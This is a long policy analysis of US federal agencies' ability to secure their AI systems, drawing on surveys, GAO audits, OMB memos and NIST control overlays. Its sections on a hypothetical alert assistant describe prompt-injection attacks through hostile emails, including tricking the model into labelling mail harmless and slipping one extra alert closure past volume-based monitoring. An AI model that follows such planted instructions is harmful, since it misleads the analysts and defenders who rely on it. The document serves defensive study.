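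EY asked its questions before many agencies had tried AI agents, but Booz Allen's *AI is Now the Central Challenge of Federal Cybersecurity* (2026) covers them. The consulting firm and Market Connections surveyed over 100 federal officials involved in IT and cybersecurity in April 2026. Seven percent said their agencies had agents in production and another 51 percent said their agencies were piloting or testing them, for a total of 58 percent. Only 28 percent of all respondents were very or extremely confident that their agencies could deploy agents securely, while half were moderately confident. Even if everyone in that 28 percent worked at an agency with agents, more than half of the respondents at such agencies were less than very confident.

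In Booz Allen's survey, 31 percent of respondents said their agencies were fully or substantially prepared to use AI for defense, close to the 28 percent who were confident of securing AI agents. The two questions use different scales, so the 3-point difference is not meaningful by itself. But if agencies were much better at using AI for defense than at securing it, one would expect a much larger difference. Only 6 percent called their agencies fully prepared, which Booz Allen defined as having AI-based cybersecurity systems actively deployed. This casts some doubt on how widely agencies use AI for defense beyond trying it out.

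MeriTalk's *Reducing Risk, Increasing Resilience*, a survey of 100 federal cybersecurity professionals in July and August 2026, is less useful for this comparison. According to MeriTalk, which ran the survey with the conference organizer Billington CyberSecurity, progress on "AI-enabled threats and defense" trailed its importance by 32 points, the largest shortfall of any area reported. That category covers the use of AI by both attackers and defenders, but not the security of agencies' own AI systems. Ninety percent of respondents also said attackers were adopting AI faster than defenders. Both results suggest that federal professionals are unhappy with how agencies use AI, so they hardly support the idea that agencies use it well.

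The sharpest contrast between using and testing AI comes from a survey of 111 national security specialists in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. More than eight in ten thought AI would very likely improve every cyber defense task they were asked about, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But respondents said the government had underinvested in testing for years and had no independent way to check developers' claims about their models. In the report's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, say this gap has persisted since the Pentagon's early AI projects.

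That supports the claim that assurance lags, and it comes from people who know national security well. It is weaker evidence about relative skill, because the respondents were optimistic about what the technology will do but critical of what the government can do now. Someone could believe both that AI will transform cyber defense and that agencies are currently bad at using it. The respondents also warned against focusing too much on what is unique to AI. They thought basic cybersecurity failures were likely to be the biggest cause of problems such as stolen models and manipulated AI systems.

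### How much weight the percentages can bear

For a random sample of n people and a result near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 7 points for EY's 200 respondents and 10 points for a survey of 100. The true figure behind EY's 47 percent for adversarial defenses could therefore be between 40 and 54 percent. Booz Allen's 58 percent with agents and 28 percent with high confidence are far apart even with a 10-point margin, but the difference between its 28 and 31 percent is within the margin of error.

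These margins assume that every relevant federal employee had an equal chance of being in the survey. Neither EY nor Booz Allen reports how Market Connections found its respondents or how many people declined to answer. Officials who agree to answer a survey about AI may be more involved with it, or more worried about it, than their colleagues. Market Connections helped run both surveys, so some of the same people may have answered both. This makes the surveys' agreement weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate samples would be.

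The respondents also may not have known enough to answer. In EY's sample, 84 percent were involved in cybersecurity but only 43 percent in AI, so most were describing the protection of systems outside their own area. About a third had IT jobs. Others worked in purchasing, project management or accounting, and may have known what their agency bought but not whether anyone tested it with simulated attacks before it went live.

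The percentages also count people rather than agencies. Roughly 11 of EY's civilian respondents worked at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and about 21 of its defense respondents worked for the Army. Two colleagues could give opposite answers about the same system, and both would count. EY's white paper says that nearly two-thirds of agencies use AI in cybersecurity, but the figure is actually nearly two-thirds of respondents. Surveying more people recruited in the same way would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't fix these problems.

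The sponsors also have something to gain. EY and Booz Allen sell services to federal agencies, so they benefit when the government lacks its own expertise. MeriTalk's survey received funding from General Dynamics Information Technology, a federal contractor, and Horizon3.ai, a security company whose federal director used the results to call for continuous testing from an attacker's perspective. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the think tank's survey.

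None of this means that the sponsors distorted the answers. They have more influence over which questions are asked and which results make the headline. The tie in EY's survey results doesn't fit the white paper's argument, and EY published it anyway, which is a reason to take it seriously.

The biggest weakness in the evidence is that self-ratings don't measure skill. An official may honestly report that her agency has adversarial defenses because the vendor put a filter in front of the alert assistant. Unless someone has attacked the assistant and measured how often the attacks succeed, she doesn't know whether the filter stops many of them. Similarly, an official who reports "stress tests" could mean three weeks of work by experienced red teamers or an afternoon spent trying a list of old attacks.

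It's unclear whether self-ratings are likely to be too high or too low. An official who has never seen a successful prompt injection may think the filter is enough and rate her agency too highly, while one who has spent a month getting past filters may give a better-protected agency a lower rating. The low confidence in both surveys could therefore partly reflect good judgment, since passing a test doesn't prove that a system is secure and a well-informed official has reason to avoid the words "very confident."

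Administrative records can't easily show whether agencies are weaker at securing AI than at using it. GAO found that agencies' counts of their cybersecurity staff were incomplete and unreliable, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Sees Gaps in Federal Cyber Workforce Data*.

### A lag in assurance doesn't prove a difference in skill

Untested AI systems are evidence of weak skills only if a lack of skill is why agencies didn't test them. The officials in these surveys name several other obstacles. When EY asked what held back responsible AI in cybersecurity, 62 percent of respondents named budget or cost, 51 percent limited technical expertise, 42 percent limited internal resources and 40 percent a lack of clear direction. Expertise ranked second, so skill is part of the problem, but respondents could choose any number of answers and EY didn't ask which obstacle mattered most.

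Responsibility is another obstacle. Booz Allen asked who would be primarily accountable if an AI agent caused a security incident or failed. Only 10 percent named a cybersecurity or risk office, while 26 percent named the program that owns the process and 22 percent said nobody had settled the question. An agency with an excellent red team could still deploy an untested agent because the program office never asked the team to test it.

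Better tools might help, along with more skilled people. When Booz Allen asked what would make respondents more confident about expanding their use of agents, 56 percent chose better tools for monitoring agents' behavior and 44 percent chose playbooks and best practices. More skilled staff wasn't among the possible answers, so the result can't show that respondents cared more about tools than skills.

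When officials complain about a lack of skills, their complaints also cover using AI. The 51 percent in EY's survey were describing an obstacle to adopting or expanding AI in cybersecurity, not specifically to protecting AI systems. In Booz Allen's survey, 36 percent ranked a lack of skilled personnel among the top two barriers to AI-powered defenses. In MeriTalk's, 45 percent cited shortages of specialized cybersecurity skills as a barrier to stronger cyber resilience. Agencies short of people in both areas may still be worse at securing AI, but these answers can't show whether they are.

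There is still a decent argument that agencies are less skilled at securing AI than at using it. An analyst can learn to check the alert assistant's summaries fairly quickly, but few people have the mix of skills needed to test it by attacking it, so agencies probably have fewer of them than they need. This is an inference from how hard the jobs are, and nobody has confirmed it by measuring what federal employees can do.

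A fair test would have to measure both skills in the same agencies. Analysts could use an AI assistant to work through 200 alerts, including 20 with confident but wrong summaries, and testers would count how many of the errors the analysts missed. A security team from the same agency could spend two weeks attacking a copy of the assistant that has ten known weaknesses, and testers would count how many the team found.

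The raw scores still couldn't be compared directly, because catching 15 of 20 bad summaries isn't better or worse than finding six of ten weaknesses. The testers would need a passing mark for each job, such as the lowest score at which the agency would let someone do the work unsupervised. If most analysts passed and most security teams failed, that would be good evidence that agencies are weaker at securing AI than at using it. None of the surveys or expert reports includes such a test.

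## Why did agencies learn to use AI in defense before learning to secure it?

The most likely reason is that agencies bought AI inside security products that vendors had already built and tested. Some people blame unclear responsibility, since nobody in an agency was clearly assigned to test whether the model could withstand attacks. Others blame federal policy, which pushed agencies to adopt AI while the detailed guidance on protecting it was still in draft. All of these are probably true to some degree, but nobody seems to have studied the cause directly, so the evidence for each comes from audits and documents written for other purposes.

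### AI inside commercial security products

An agency that bought a malware scanner ten years ago often bought a machine learning model with it. The vendor collected malicious files from many customers, trained and tested the model, and sent out new versions. The agency's analysts saw only the alerts. False alerts wasted their time, so they soon learned which kinds were usually false and which to investigate first. They had no similar way to learn how an attacker might fool the model, because the vendor kept the training data and test results, and malware that got past the scanner produced no alert.

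This account fits the timing. Security software has used AI for decades. Swanson warned Congress about the shortage of AI security expertise in December 2023, a few months before OMB issued its first government-wide memo on managing agencies' own AI. Policies written in 2025 and 2026 therefore can't have caused the shortage.

Buying AI ready-made explains agencies' lag in securing it only in combination with the lack of standard tests. Agencies also buy their operating systems and firewalls, and they have learned to secure those reasonably well. An administrator can compare a purchased operating system with a published list of safe settings and scan it for known flaws, but nothing comparable exists for a purchased model. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), NIST officials told auditors that there are no well-defined, universal tests for AI because AI services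 are so varied and complex.

The same audit is the best evidence on how agencies buy AI. GAO examined 13 acquisitions at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. In some cases the agency had never asked for AI. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that met no requirement GSA had written. GAO warns that a purchase without AI terms can bring unexpected costs and "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability. Unrequested AI is also a security problem because the agency has not planned to test it.

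Agencies often buy AI as a service that the vendor runs and updates. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm did. That is a good reason to buy AI as a service, but doing so leaves even more of the knowledge with the vendor. Because the vendor updates the service, an agency may also be running a different model from the one it assessed a few months earlier.

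GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so they can't represent federal purchases as a whole, but they are good evidence that agencies sometimes follow vendors' lead. Because only one of the acquisitions was a cyber defense tool, they are weaker evidence that security teams fell behind this way.

### What a buyer can demand

OMB's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, sets out how agencies should buy AI. GAO's summary shows that agencies have a fair amount of power as buyers. The right-hand column below applies each provision to the hypothetical alert assistant and goes beyond the memo itself.

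| Stage | Under M-25-22 | What an expert buyer might add |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Form a team that includes cybersecurity, privacy and legal experts | Put someone on the team who has attacked language models |
| Choosing a vendor | Test proposed systems before the award (encouraged) | Send each bidder's assistant emails containing hidden instructions |
| Writing the contract | Include terms on data, privacy, testing and risk management | Require notice of model changes and permission to run attack tests |
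| Before use | Obtain an authorization to operate | Give the authorizing official the measured attack success rate |
| In use | Monitor and evaluate the system regularly | Repeat the attacks after every model change |

The memo also advises agencies that run independent evaluations to use data the vendor can't see and that is as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use. For the alert assistant, the agency could hold back 1,000 of its own forwarded emails. That would stop a vendor from tuning its product to the test, but the agency would still need someone to write the hostile emails.

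### Whether buyers know what to ask for

GAO's evidence here is more convincing because officials at all five agencies it interviewed, including the Commerce Department, reported the same problems. They said they had limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers, and found it hard to define requirements and contract terms and to choose testing methods.

A VA team buying AI to help with benefits claims struggled to decide how to score bids because it lacked technical expertise. It also found that the department's standard security language didn't adequately protect veterans' information, so it began writing its own. Its officials said standard government-wide clauses would help. Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, began without well-defined requirements because officials wanted the technology quickly. They then found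 they couldn't hold vendors to account for weekly deliverables, and have since been adding performance requirements ahead of follow-on contracts.

The only cyber defense tool in the sample belongs to CISA, which uses machine learning to spot unusual network activity. CISA officials relied on experts to oversee the vendor but had trouble getting access to data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, which they said delayed their acquisition work. If the agency that helps defend civilian networks has this trouble, smaller agencies probably do too. The case also weakens the claim that agencies learned to use AI in defense first, because CISA was short of the people it needed to do that.

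Agencies that know what to ask of a vendor can't always require it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities write disaster plans, and it used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That contract did not allow FEMA to require further testing by the vendor after the award. Agencies may face this problem more often, since executive orders in March and April 2025 directed them to buy commercial products where possible and to consolidate purchasing in GSA.

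Central purchasing could also help, since one expert team could negotiate good security terms for all agencies. GSA's USAi platform, which gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots, shows how that might work. GSA reused contract terms that had worked before, limited vendors' access to chat data, and tested the models before awarding multi-year contracts. However, GAO describes these as tests of performance and reliability, and a model can do well on them and still follow a hidden instruction in an email.

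Agencies haven't been learning much from each other, either. GAO found that none of the four departments required its officials to record lessons from AI purchases, and officials at all the agencies said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. FEMA staff, for instance, never wrote down that a damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. GAO recommended that the four departments start collecting such lessons, and all four agreed.

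### Whose job is it to test the model?

Even a good contract doesn't settle who inside the agency runs the attacks. The CAIO's staff are mainly responsible for whether AI is useful and works well, and the CISO's staff for whether systems are secure, so both could overlook a model.

Suppose the CAIO's team runs the alert assistant on old phishing emails, finds that it misses 0.5 percent, and records it as tested. The CISO's assessors see that record, find nothing wrong with the ordinary controls, and approve the assistant. The vendor has told both teams that it red-teams its models. Each group has done its own job properly, but none has tested this assistant with an email designed to attack it.

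The two offices' incentives make this worse. A CAIO under pressure to show that the agency is adopting AI gains little from a test that may mainly cause delay. A CISO can insist on a delay but has to justify it, and without the test she can cite only a general worry.

There is little direct evidence that this happens often. In Booz Allen's survey, about a fifth of respondents said nobody had decided who would be accountable if an AI agent failed. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents also called for clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, but they were discussing how to respond to incidents rather than how to test systems beforehand.

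GAO's audit is, if anything, mild evidence against the idea. Officials described six main kinds of difficulty in buying AI, and confusion between the CAIO and the CISO was not among them. That doesn't rule the idea out, because GAO was asking about procurement and kept only the problems that most of its agencies raised. Officials may also miss this kind of gap because each office believes the other has covered it.

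The audit shows that agencies can close the gap when they try. For USAi, GSA reported that its senior officers for AI, information, privacy and cybersecurity coordinated closely. Maven's officials built teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers. Both are large programs with senior attention, so an office buying a small alert assistant may not do the same.

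### What agencies were told to do, and when

If policy caused the lag, instructions to use AI should have come earlier or been firmer than instructions to secure it. The evidence that they were firmer is much stronger than the evidence that they came earlier.

| Date | On using AI | On securing AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | M-25-21 tells agencies to speed up their use of AI | M-25-21 requires testing of high-impact AI, and M-25-22 covers security in purchasing |
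| June 2025 | A cybersecurity order opens defense research data to academics | The same order adds AI flaws to existing vulnerability tracking |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan promotes faster federal adoption | The plan asks NIST to add AI to incident-response guidance |
| August 2025 | GSA announces government-wide deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | NIST proposes control overlays for AI |
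| December 2025 | NIST's preliminary Cyber AI Profile covers AI for defense | The Profile also covers the security of AI systems |
| January 2026 | | NIST outlines its first overlay |
| June 2026 | An executive order on AI and security gives CISA more work defending federal systems | |
| August 2026 | NIST drafts a guide to reviewing security programs with AI | |
| November 2026 | | NIST drafts a new catalog of attacks, focused on AI agents |

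Agencies received both kinds of instructions on the same day in April 2025. They had earlier instructions too, but President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order in January 2025, and the accompanying OMB memos on managing and buying AI were also rescinded. Any agency that had started building a testing program around those memos had to check it against new rules about a year later.

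M-25-21 has the strictest testing duty. Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and it must keep monitoring the system afterwards. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model can test it by querying it and studying the answers. But these duties apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on interests such as civil rights and human safety.

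An assistant that ranks alerts doesn't obviously do that. An agency might reasonably decide that it did if the assistant could lock employees out of their accounts, or if the network it guarded served a hospital. Otherwise the special testing duty wouldn't apply, and only the ordinary security rules would. The duty also seems mainly concerned with accuracy and harm to the public, so an agency could probably satisfy much of it by testing with realistic but harmless inputs. And the CAIO, whose job includes promoting AI, can waive the minimum practices for a particular system after a written finding.

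The June 2025 cybersecurity order came closer to addressing attackers. It gave the Defense Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence until November 1, 2025, to add flaws and compromises in AI software to their existing processes for managing vulnerabilities. They also had to share technical signs that someone had compromised an AI system. Those processes work well for a bug in a machine learning library, which has a version number and a patch, but less well for prompt injection, which the vendor may be unable to patch. The order also did not tell every agency to attack its own AI systems and measure the results.

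That order replaced broader provisions from January 2025, which had included research on designing secure AI systems and a Pentagon program to use advanced AI for cyber defense. The revision cut back plans for both securing AI and using it, which suggests that the White House didn't care only about use.

By 2026 agencies' use of AI was well ahead of the guidance. In April, about half of the officials in Booz Allen's survey said their agencies were piloting or testing AI agents, a technology that NIST had placed last in its list of planned overlays. In August NIST published its draft guide to reviewing security programs with AI, with sample prompts that agencies could use immediately. The draft stresses that its examples are not assurance methods, according to MeriTalk.

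New guidance on securing AI continued to appear, but much of it was written for AI developers and data center operators rather than federal agencies. NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the audience as developers of the most advanced models. A draft on protecting the data centers that run AI focuses mostly on the companies operating them, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*.

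The policy explanation has good documentary support. Agencies had products, contracts and sample prompts for using AI, but only a few general duties and many draft documents for securing it. It is less clear whether this difference affected what agencies did, since officials in EY's survey named cost and limited expertise as obstacles more often than a lack of clear direction. Even with clear rules, an agency whose staff couldn't follow them would still have an untested AI assistant.

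### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST has two projects that could make the general duties more specific. The broader one, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, from governing risk to recovering from an attack, to three areas called Secure, Defend and Thwart.

For an agency with an alert assistant, the Profile is mainly useful for helping the CISO and CAIO agree on what needs attention first. It describes goals but leaves the methods for reaching them to other publications. An agency could adopt the goal of finding weaknesses in its AI systems and still not know how to look for them.

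The Profile is voluntary and, as of December 2026, still a draft. Megas and colleagues published the preliminary version a year ago and took comments until January 30, 2026. NIST then held three online working sessions in April and May. It had planned to release a fuller version, the initial public draft, during 2026, but in mid-November its project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments." Agencies may use the preliminary text, but existing requirements stay in force until NIST finishes the Profile.

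### The control overlays

The overlays are closer to what an assessor needs. NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until the September 2026 order on terminology, when the name became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. Each overlay would adapt controls from NIST's catalog, SP 800-53, to one kind of AI.

NIST (2026) set out the plan in an annotated outline for its January workshop: an introductory volume, then one volume each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers, and AI agents. NIST began with predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or score something. Its two examples are a model that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants. The alert assistant runs on a language model, so it would fall under the generative volume, and also the agent volume once it could close alerts by itself.

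The outline describes 11 sample controls and lists nearly 50 others that NIST may add, including penetration testing. The overlay assumes that an agency has rated its system moderate and has already put the standard controls for that rating in place. Only five of the 11 samples are among those standard controls. The other six include having developers model the threats to a system, setting quality measures that a model must meet before use, and detecting unauthorized commands in its input. An agency that did only what the moderate rating requires could therefore skip the samples most closely tied to attacks on the model.

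NIST also left the wording of all 11 requirements unchanged. It explained what each one means for AI, and for one, vulnerability scanning, it suggested scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk.

Agencies already have to apply the catalog's controls to their systems, and Mondaq notes that contractors must do so under federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. But the overlays are optional, and organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful, according to NIST.

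An agency with an alert assistant rated moderate must therefore limit the assistant's access rights, but it doesn't have to follow NIST's overlays on what that means for an AI system. OMB or a contract could make the overlays compulsory, as contracts have done with earlier NIST publications.

The schedule has also slipped. NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but the January outline moved that to April–June 2026. After the autumn name change, the project page still listed the overlays as something NIST "will develop" and offered the January outline for download. As of December 2026, there appears to be no full draft of any overlay. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources.

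### Limiting what the alert assistant can do

One of the sample controls, least privilege, means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. NIST extends this to AI models and agents, and suggests giving each service its own identity and restricting it to specific data. NIST wrote the guidance for predictive AI, but it also applies easily to the alert assistant.

An administrator starts by listing the accounts the assistant uses. It reads email through an account it shares with two other tools, so she gives it its own, and the logs now show which tool did what. Next she checks what it can read. It has access to the whole staff directory, including home phone numbers, but needs only names and offices, so she removes its access to the rest. Then she checks what it can do. It proposes account lockouts for an analyst to approve, but it also has permission to carry them out,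 so she revokes that permission. A checklist could guide her through these steps, and an assessor could confirm them in an afternoon.

The assistant now satisfies the control, but an attacker can still try to hijack it because its job is to read email from strangers and close low-priority alerts.

A specialist would consider the assistant's permissions together. Reading outsiders' email and closing alerts are each fairly safe alone, but an assistant that does both lets a stranger influence which alerts an analyst sees. The specialist might split the assistant in two, so that one part reads email and the other closes alerts without ever seeing the email. She would then have to decide what the first part may pass to the second. Limiting it to a choice of five fixed labels would keep it from passing on the attacker's instruction, as it could in a written summary, although the attacker might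 still trick it into choosing "harmless." She would have to attack the new design to learn how often that works.

### Where a checklist runs out

Several of the other sample controls leave similar decisions to the agency:

- Impact analysis: NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behavior. An assessor can confirm that someone wrote an analysis of the vendor's latest update. It takes a specialist to see that the analysis is worthless if nobody repeated the attacks.
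- Monitoring: automated tools should flag activity outside established limits, and someone has to set the limits. If the assistant closes 300 alerts a day and the attacker needs it to close one more, no limit on the daily total will catch him.
- Unauthorized commands: NIST suggests screening a model's input for system commands, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence.
- Quality measures: a model shouldn't go into use until it meets the agency's own standards, which can include resistance to known attacks. The agency has to choose the number itself.

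The answers also go out of date. The sample controls refer to attacks by their numbers in NIST's 2025 catalog, and in November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on AI agents. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The agency therefore needs someone who can keep attacking the alert assistant for as long as it is in use.

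## Do agencies have the people to secure their AI systems?

Agencies probably lack the people to secure their AI systems, at least in the agencies that auditors have examined most closely, but nobody has counted the federal employees who could do that job. The closest count is in GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025), for which 23 civilian agencies reported at least 63,934 federal cyber staff as of April 2024. GAO called the data incomplete and unreliable. Even an accurate count of cyber staff would be a poor measure of AI security expertise, because it would include almost everyone who works in federal IT.

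### What the federal count includes

GAO used OPM's definition of the cyber workforce, which covers anyone who does IT, cybersecurity or "cyber-related" work, from IT project managers to people who test networks by breaking into them. The figure excludes Defense Department staff and intelligence-related staff, who probably include many of the government's best offensive hackers.

Agencies differ on how much cyber work makes someone a cyber employee. The Environmental Protection Agency assigns a cyber code to any job that involves spending at least 10 percent of the time on such work, while the State Department's threshold is 25 percent. Seventeen of the 23 agencies had no defined threshold.

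Some of the errors are large. The Department of Agriculture reported 89 percent fewer cyber employees than OPM's records showed. DHS gave 688 IT management employees the code for jobs with no IT or cyber work. When GAO asked about this, DHS officials said OPM alone decides whether a code is correct. OPM officials said agencies are responsible for the quality of their data, and that OPM doesn't check the codes they assign.

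The contractor figures are even less reliable, which matters because agencies buy so much of their AI expertise. Agencies reported 4,151 contractor staff and $5.2 billion in contractor labor costs, or about $1.26 million per person. The average is probably that high because some agencies knew what they had spent but not how many people they had paid for. The Department of Education, for example, could give GAO a cost but not a headcount. The Department of Energy could give neither, and didn't think a manual count would produce useful information.

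The codes that agencies assign to cybersecurity jobs don't show whether an employee can secure an AI system. Each code refers to a work role, which is a standard description of a job's tasks, knowledge and skills. Two penetration testers may have the same code even if one has spent a year attacking language models and the other has never tried. A data scientist who knows how to find poisoned training data may have no cybersecurity code. Some codes may also be wrong for the job. In 2019, GAO compared the codes of 120 IT positions at six agencies with their written descriptions and found that 63 didn't match, although agencies have since carried out its recommendations.

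The count is also out of date. The Trump administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). Subtracting that number from 63,934 wouldn't give a current total, because the two figures cover different groups of jobs.

The Defense Department has a similar problem with its AI staff. GAO recommended that it set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish the work. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information.

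### Why OPM's dashboard hasn't fixed this

OPM launched its Cyber Workforce Dashboard in 2023 to give agencies a government-wide view of cyber staff and help them plan. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) examined six randomly chosen agencies, two each from those with large, medium and small IT budgets. Five weren't using the dashboard, and neither was OPM. The sixth, GSA, used the public version to compare its workforce with the rest of the government. Six agencies are too few to estimate how widely the dashboard is used across government, but OPM couldn't supply a better figure because it had stopped tracking use after the launch.

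The dashboard shows percentages rather than headcounts because OPM thinks the real numbers could help an adversary. That worry is reasonable, but leaving out the headcounts makes the dashboard much less useful for planning. If 2 percent of an agency's cyber staff are penetration testers, that could mean six people or 60. An agency can ask OPM for its own numbers, but Justice Department officials said they had twice asked for access to the dashboard and heard nothing back.

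The dashboard was also out of date in August 2025, when it still showed workforce figures from September 2024, before the 2025 cuts. OPM has since updated it.

OPM fills the dashboard largely from personnel records that agencies submit, so even a better dashboard would repeat any wrong codes the agencies assign. GAO recommended that OPM collect evidence on the dashboard's use and cost, then either improve it or shut it down. OPM partially agreed. GAO had also asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates national cyber policy from the White House, to fix the gaps in the data. By March 2026, that office had carried out none of GAO's four recommendations.

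### The IRS cut AI staff before working out which skills it needed

Audits of individual agencies are more informative than the government-wide count. In March 2026, GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI use cases in June 2025, up from the 10 the agency had reported in August 2022. A use case is an application of AI to a particular business need, such as choosing which tax returns to audit. In the first half of 2025, the IRS lost many of the people who worked on its AI use cases.

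| Group | Its work on AI | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics | Designs, develops and oversees AI projects | 63 people who worked on AI full- or part-time, about 10 percent of the unit |
| AI governance team | Keeps the AI inventory and helps projects follow federal rules | Over three-quarters, including contractors |
| Chief Technology Officer's AI team | Tries out AI tools for use across the agency | About half |
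| Procurement office | Handles contracts for AI tools and support | Over 40 percent |

Some of the 63 retired or took the government's resignation offer. Others were new employees who lost their jobs because they were still on probation. Officials said these included experts with significant education and experience in AI. Cutting recent hires first is administratively easy, but it tends to remove the people an agency has just recruited for a new technology. The IRS later rehired some of its probationary staff, then moved many of its AI employees to other work because of departures elsewhere.

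Meanwhile, the IRS planned to use more AI. In August 2025 the chief information officer of the Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, told all the department's IT organizations to start building approved AI tools into their work immediately. GAO found that the IRS had neither identified the skills it needed to support AI nor made a plan to fill the gaps. A personnel official said the Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify those gaps.

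Testers can only attack AI systems they know about, and the inventory was already unreliable before the cuts. The IRS began work in November 2022 on an AI tool that identifies employees who might be insider threats, but didn't add it to the inventory until June 2025. Insiders have a reason to fool that tool, yet a tester working from the inventory wouldn't have known it existed for more than two and a half years. Although the cuts didn't cause that delay, they left far fewer people to prevent similar ones.

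About 80 percent of the agency's AI use cases involved some contracting, and the contract often determines whether an agency may test a vendor's product by attacking it. A procurement office that has lost 40 percent of its staff has less time to negotiate that permission.

The rest of the IRS case is about AI staffing in general. GAO examined how the agency used AI, how good its inventory was and how it managed its AI investments. It didn't set out to count the people who could attack these systems, before or after the cuts. Most of the 63 had designed, developed or overseen AI projects, but people who are good at building models may not be good at attacking them.

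The cuts also hurt the agency's ability to use AI. The Chief Technology Officer's team paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. Only eight of the 126 use cases were for IT security, and five of those were still in development. The IRS case is therefore good evidence that an agency can lose AI expertise quickly, but it does little to show that the IRS was better at using AI for defense than at securing its AI systems.

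### The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division

The Defense Department has a small office, the Responsible AI Division, whose job is closer to assurance. It is part of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Officials told GAO, for a report published in October 2026, that the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring," and by streamlining policy barriers.

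The division had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department reported 378 AI use cases that month, or 126 for each person in the division. With all 10 positions filled, there would be about 38 per person. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured.

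The shortage seems to have affected other parts of the department. A council that brings those parts together to solve problems with responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been too busy to organize meetings, partly because it was writing guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

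GAO also surveyed officials responsible for 10 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). That is the most worrying answer for security, because monitoring is how the department would notice if an attacker found a weakness that testers missed. But some projects were at an early stage, when an official may reasonably not know yet. Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field.

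Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January speech that the national security risks of moving too slowly with military AI outweigh the effects of "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that doesn't fully behave as its makers intend, KJZZ reports. GAO says filling seven vacancies in an oversight office would help the department adopt AI faster, since commanders are more willing to use systems they trust. That would be a reason to fill them even for someone who shares Hegseth's concern about delay. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not done so by October 22.

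These vacancies show that the Pentagon is short of people to guide testing and monitoring, but they don't measure how many people can attack an AI system on its behalf. The division mostly supplies guidance, which the military services and defense agencies carry out with their own staff. "Responsible AI" also covers law and ethics, so the division could fill all 10 posts without hiring anyone with experience in attacks such as prompt injection.

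### Pay, hiring and clearances

Agencies that want to hire people who understand both machine learning and security compete with AI companies, banks and federal contractors. The salary costs that agencies reported to GAO average about $147,000 per cyber employee, but the data are unreliable and cover many ordinary IT jobs, so the average is only a rough guide to what a specialist would earn. The standard federal pay scale has a ceiling, and agencies can't offer company shares.

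Agencies have some ways around the pay scale. DHS has a separate personnel system for cyber staff that lets it offer salaries comparable to those at contractors. Six agencies reported offering people incentives to stay, such as higher pay rates or help with student loans.

It's unclear how well extra pay keeps cyber staff from leaving. The Department of Energy paid a bonus to cyber employees who had rare skills and seemed likely to leave. After a year, the rate of departures had fallen in four of the eight work roles it tracked, stayed the same in one and risen slightly in three. In the department's survey, 61 percent of recipients said the bonus had actively supported their decision to stay. These results are mildly encouraging, but people who receive a bonus have a reason to praise it, and the department had no comparison group. Even this limited evaluation is unusual, since agencies had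 evaluated only 13 of the 129 schemes for hiring, training or keeping cyber staff that they told GAO about.

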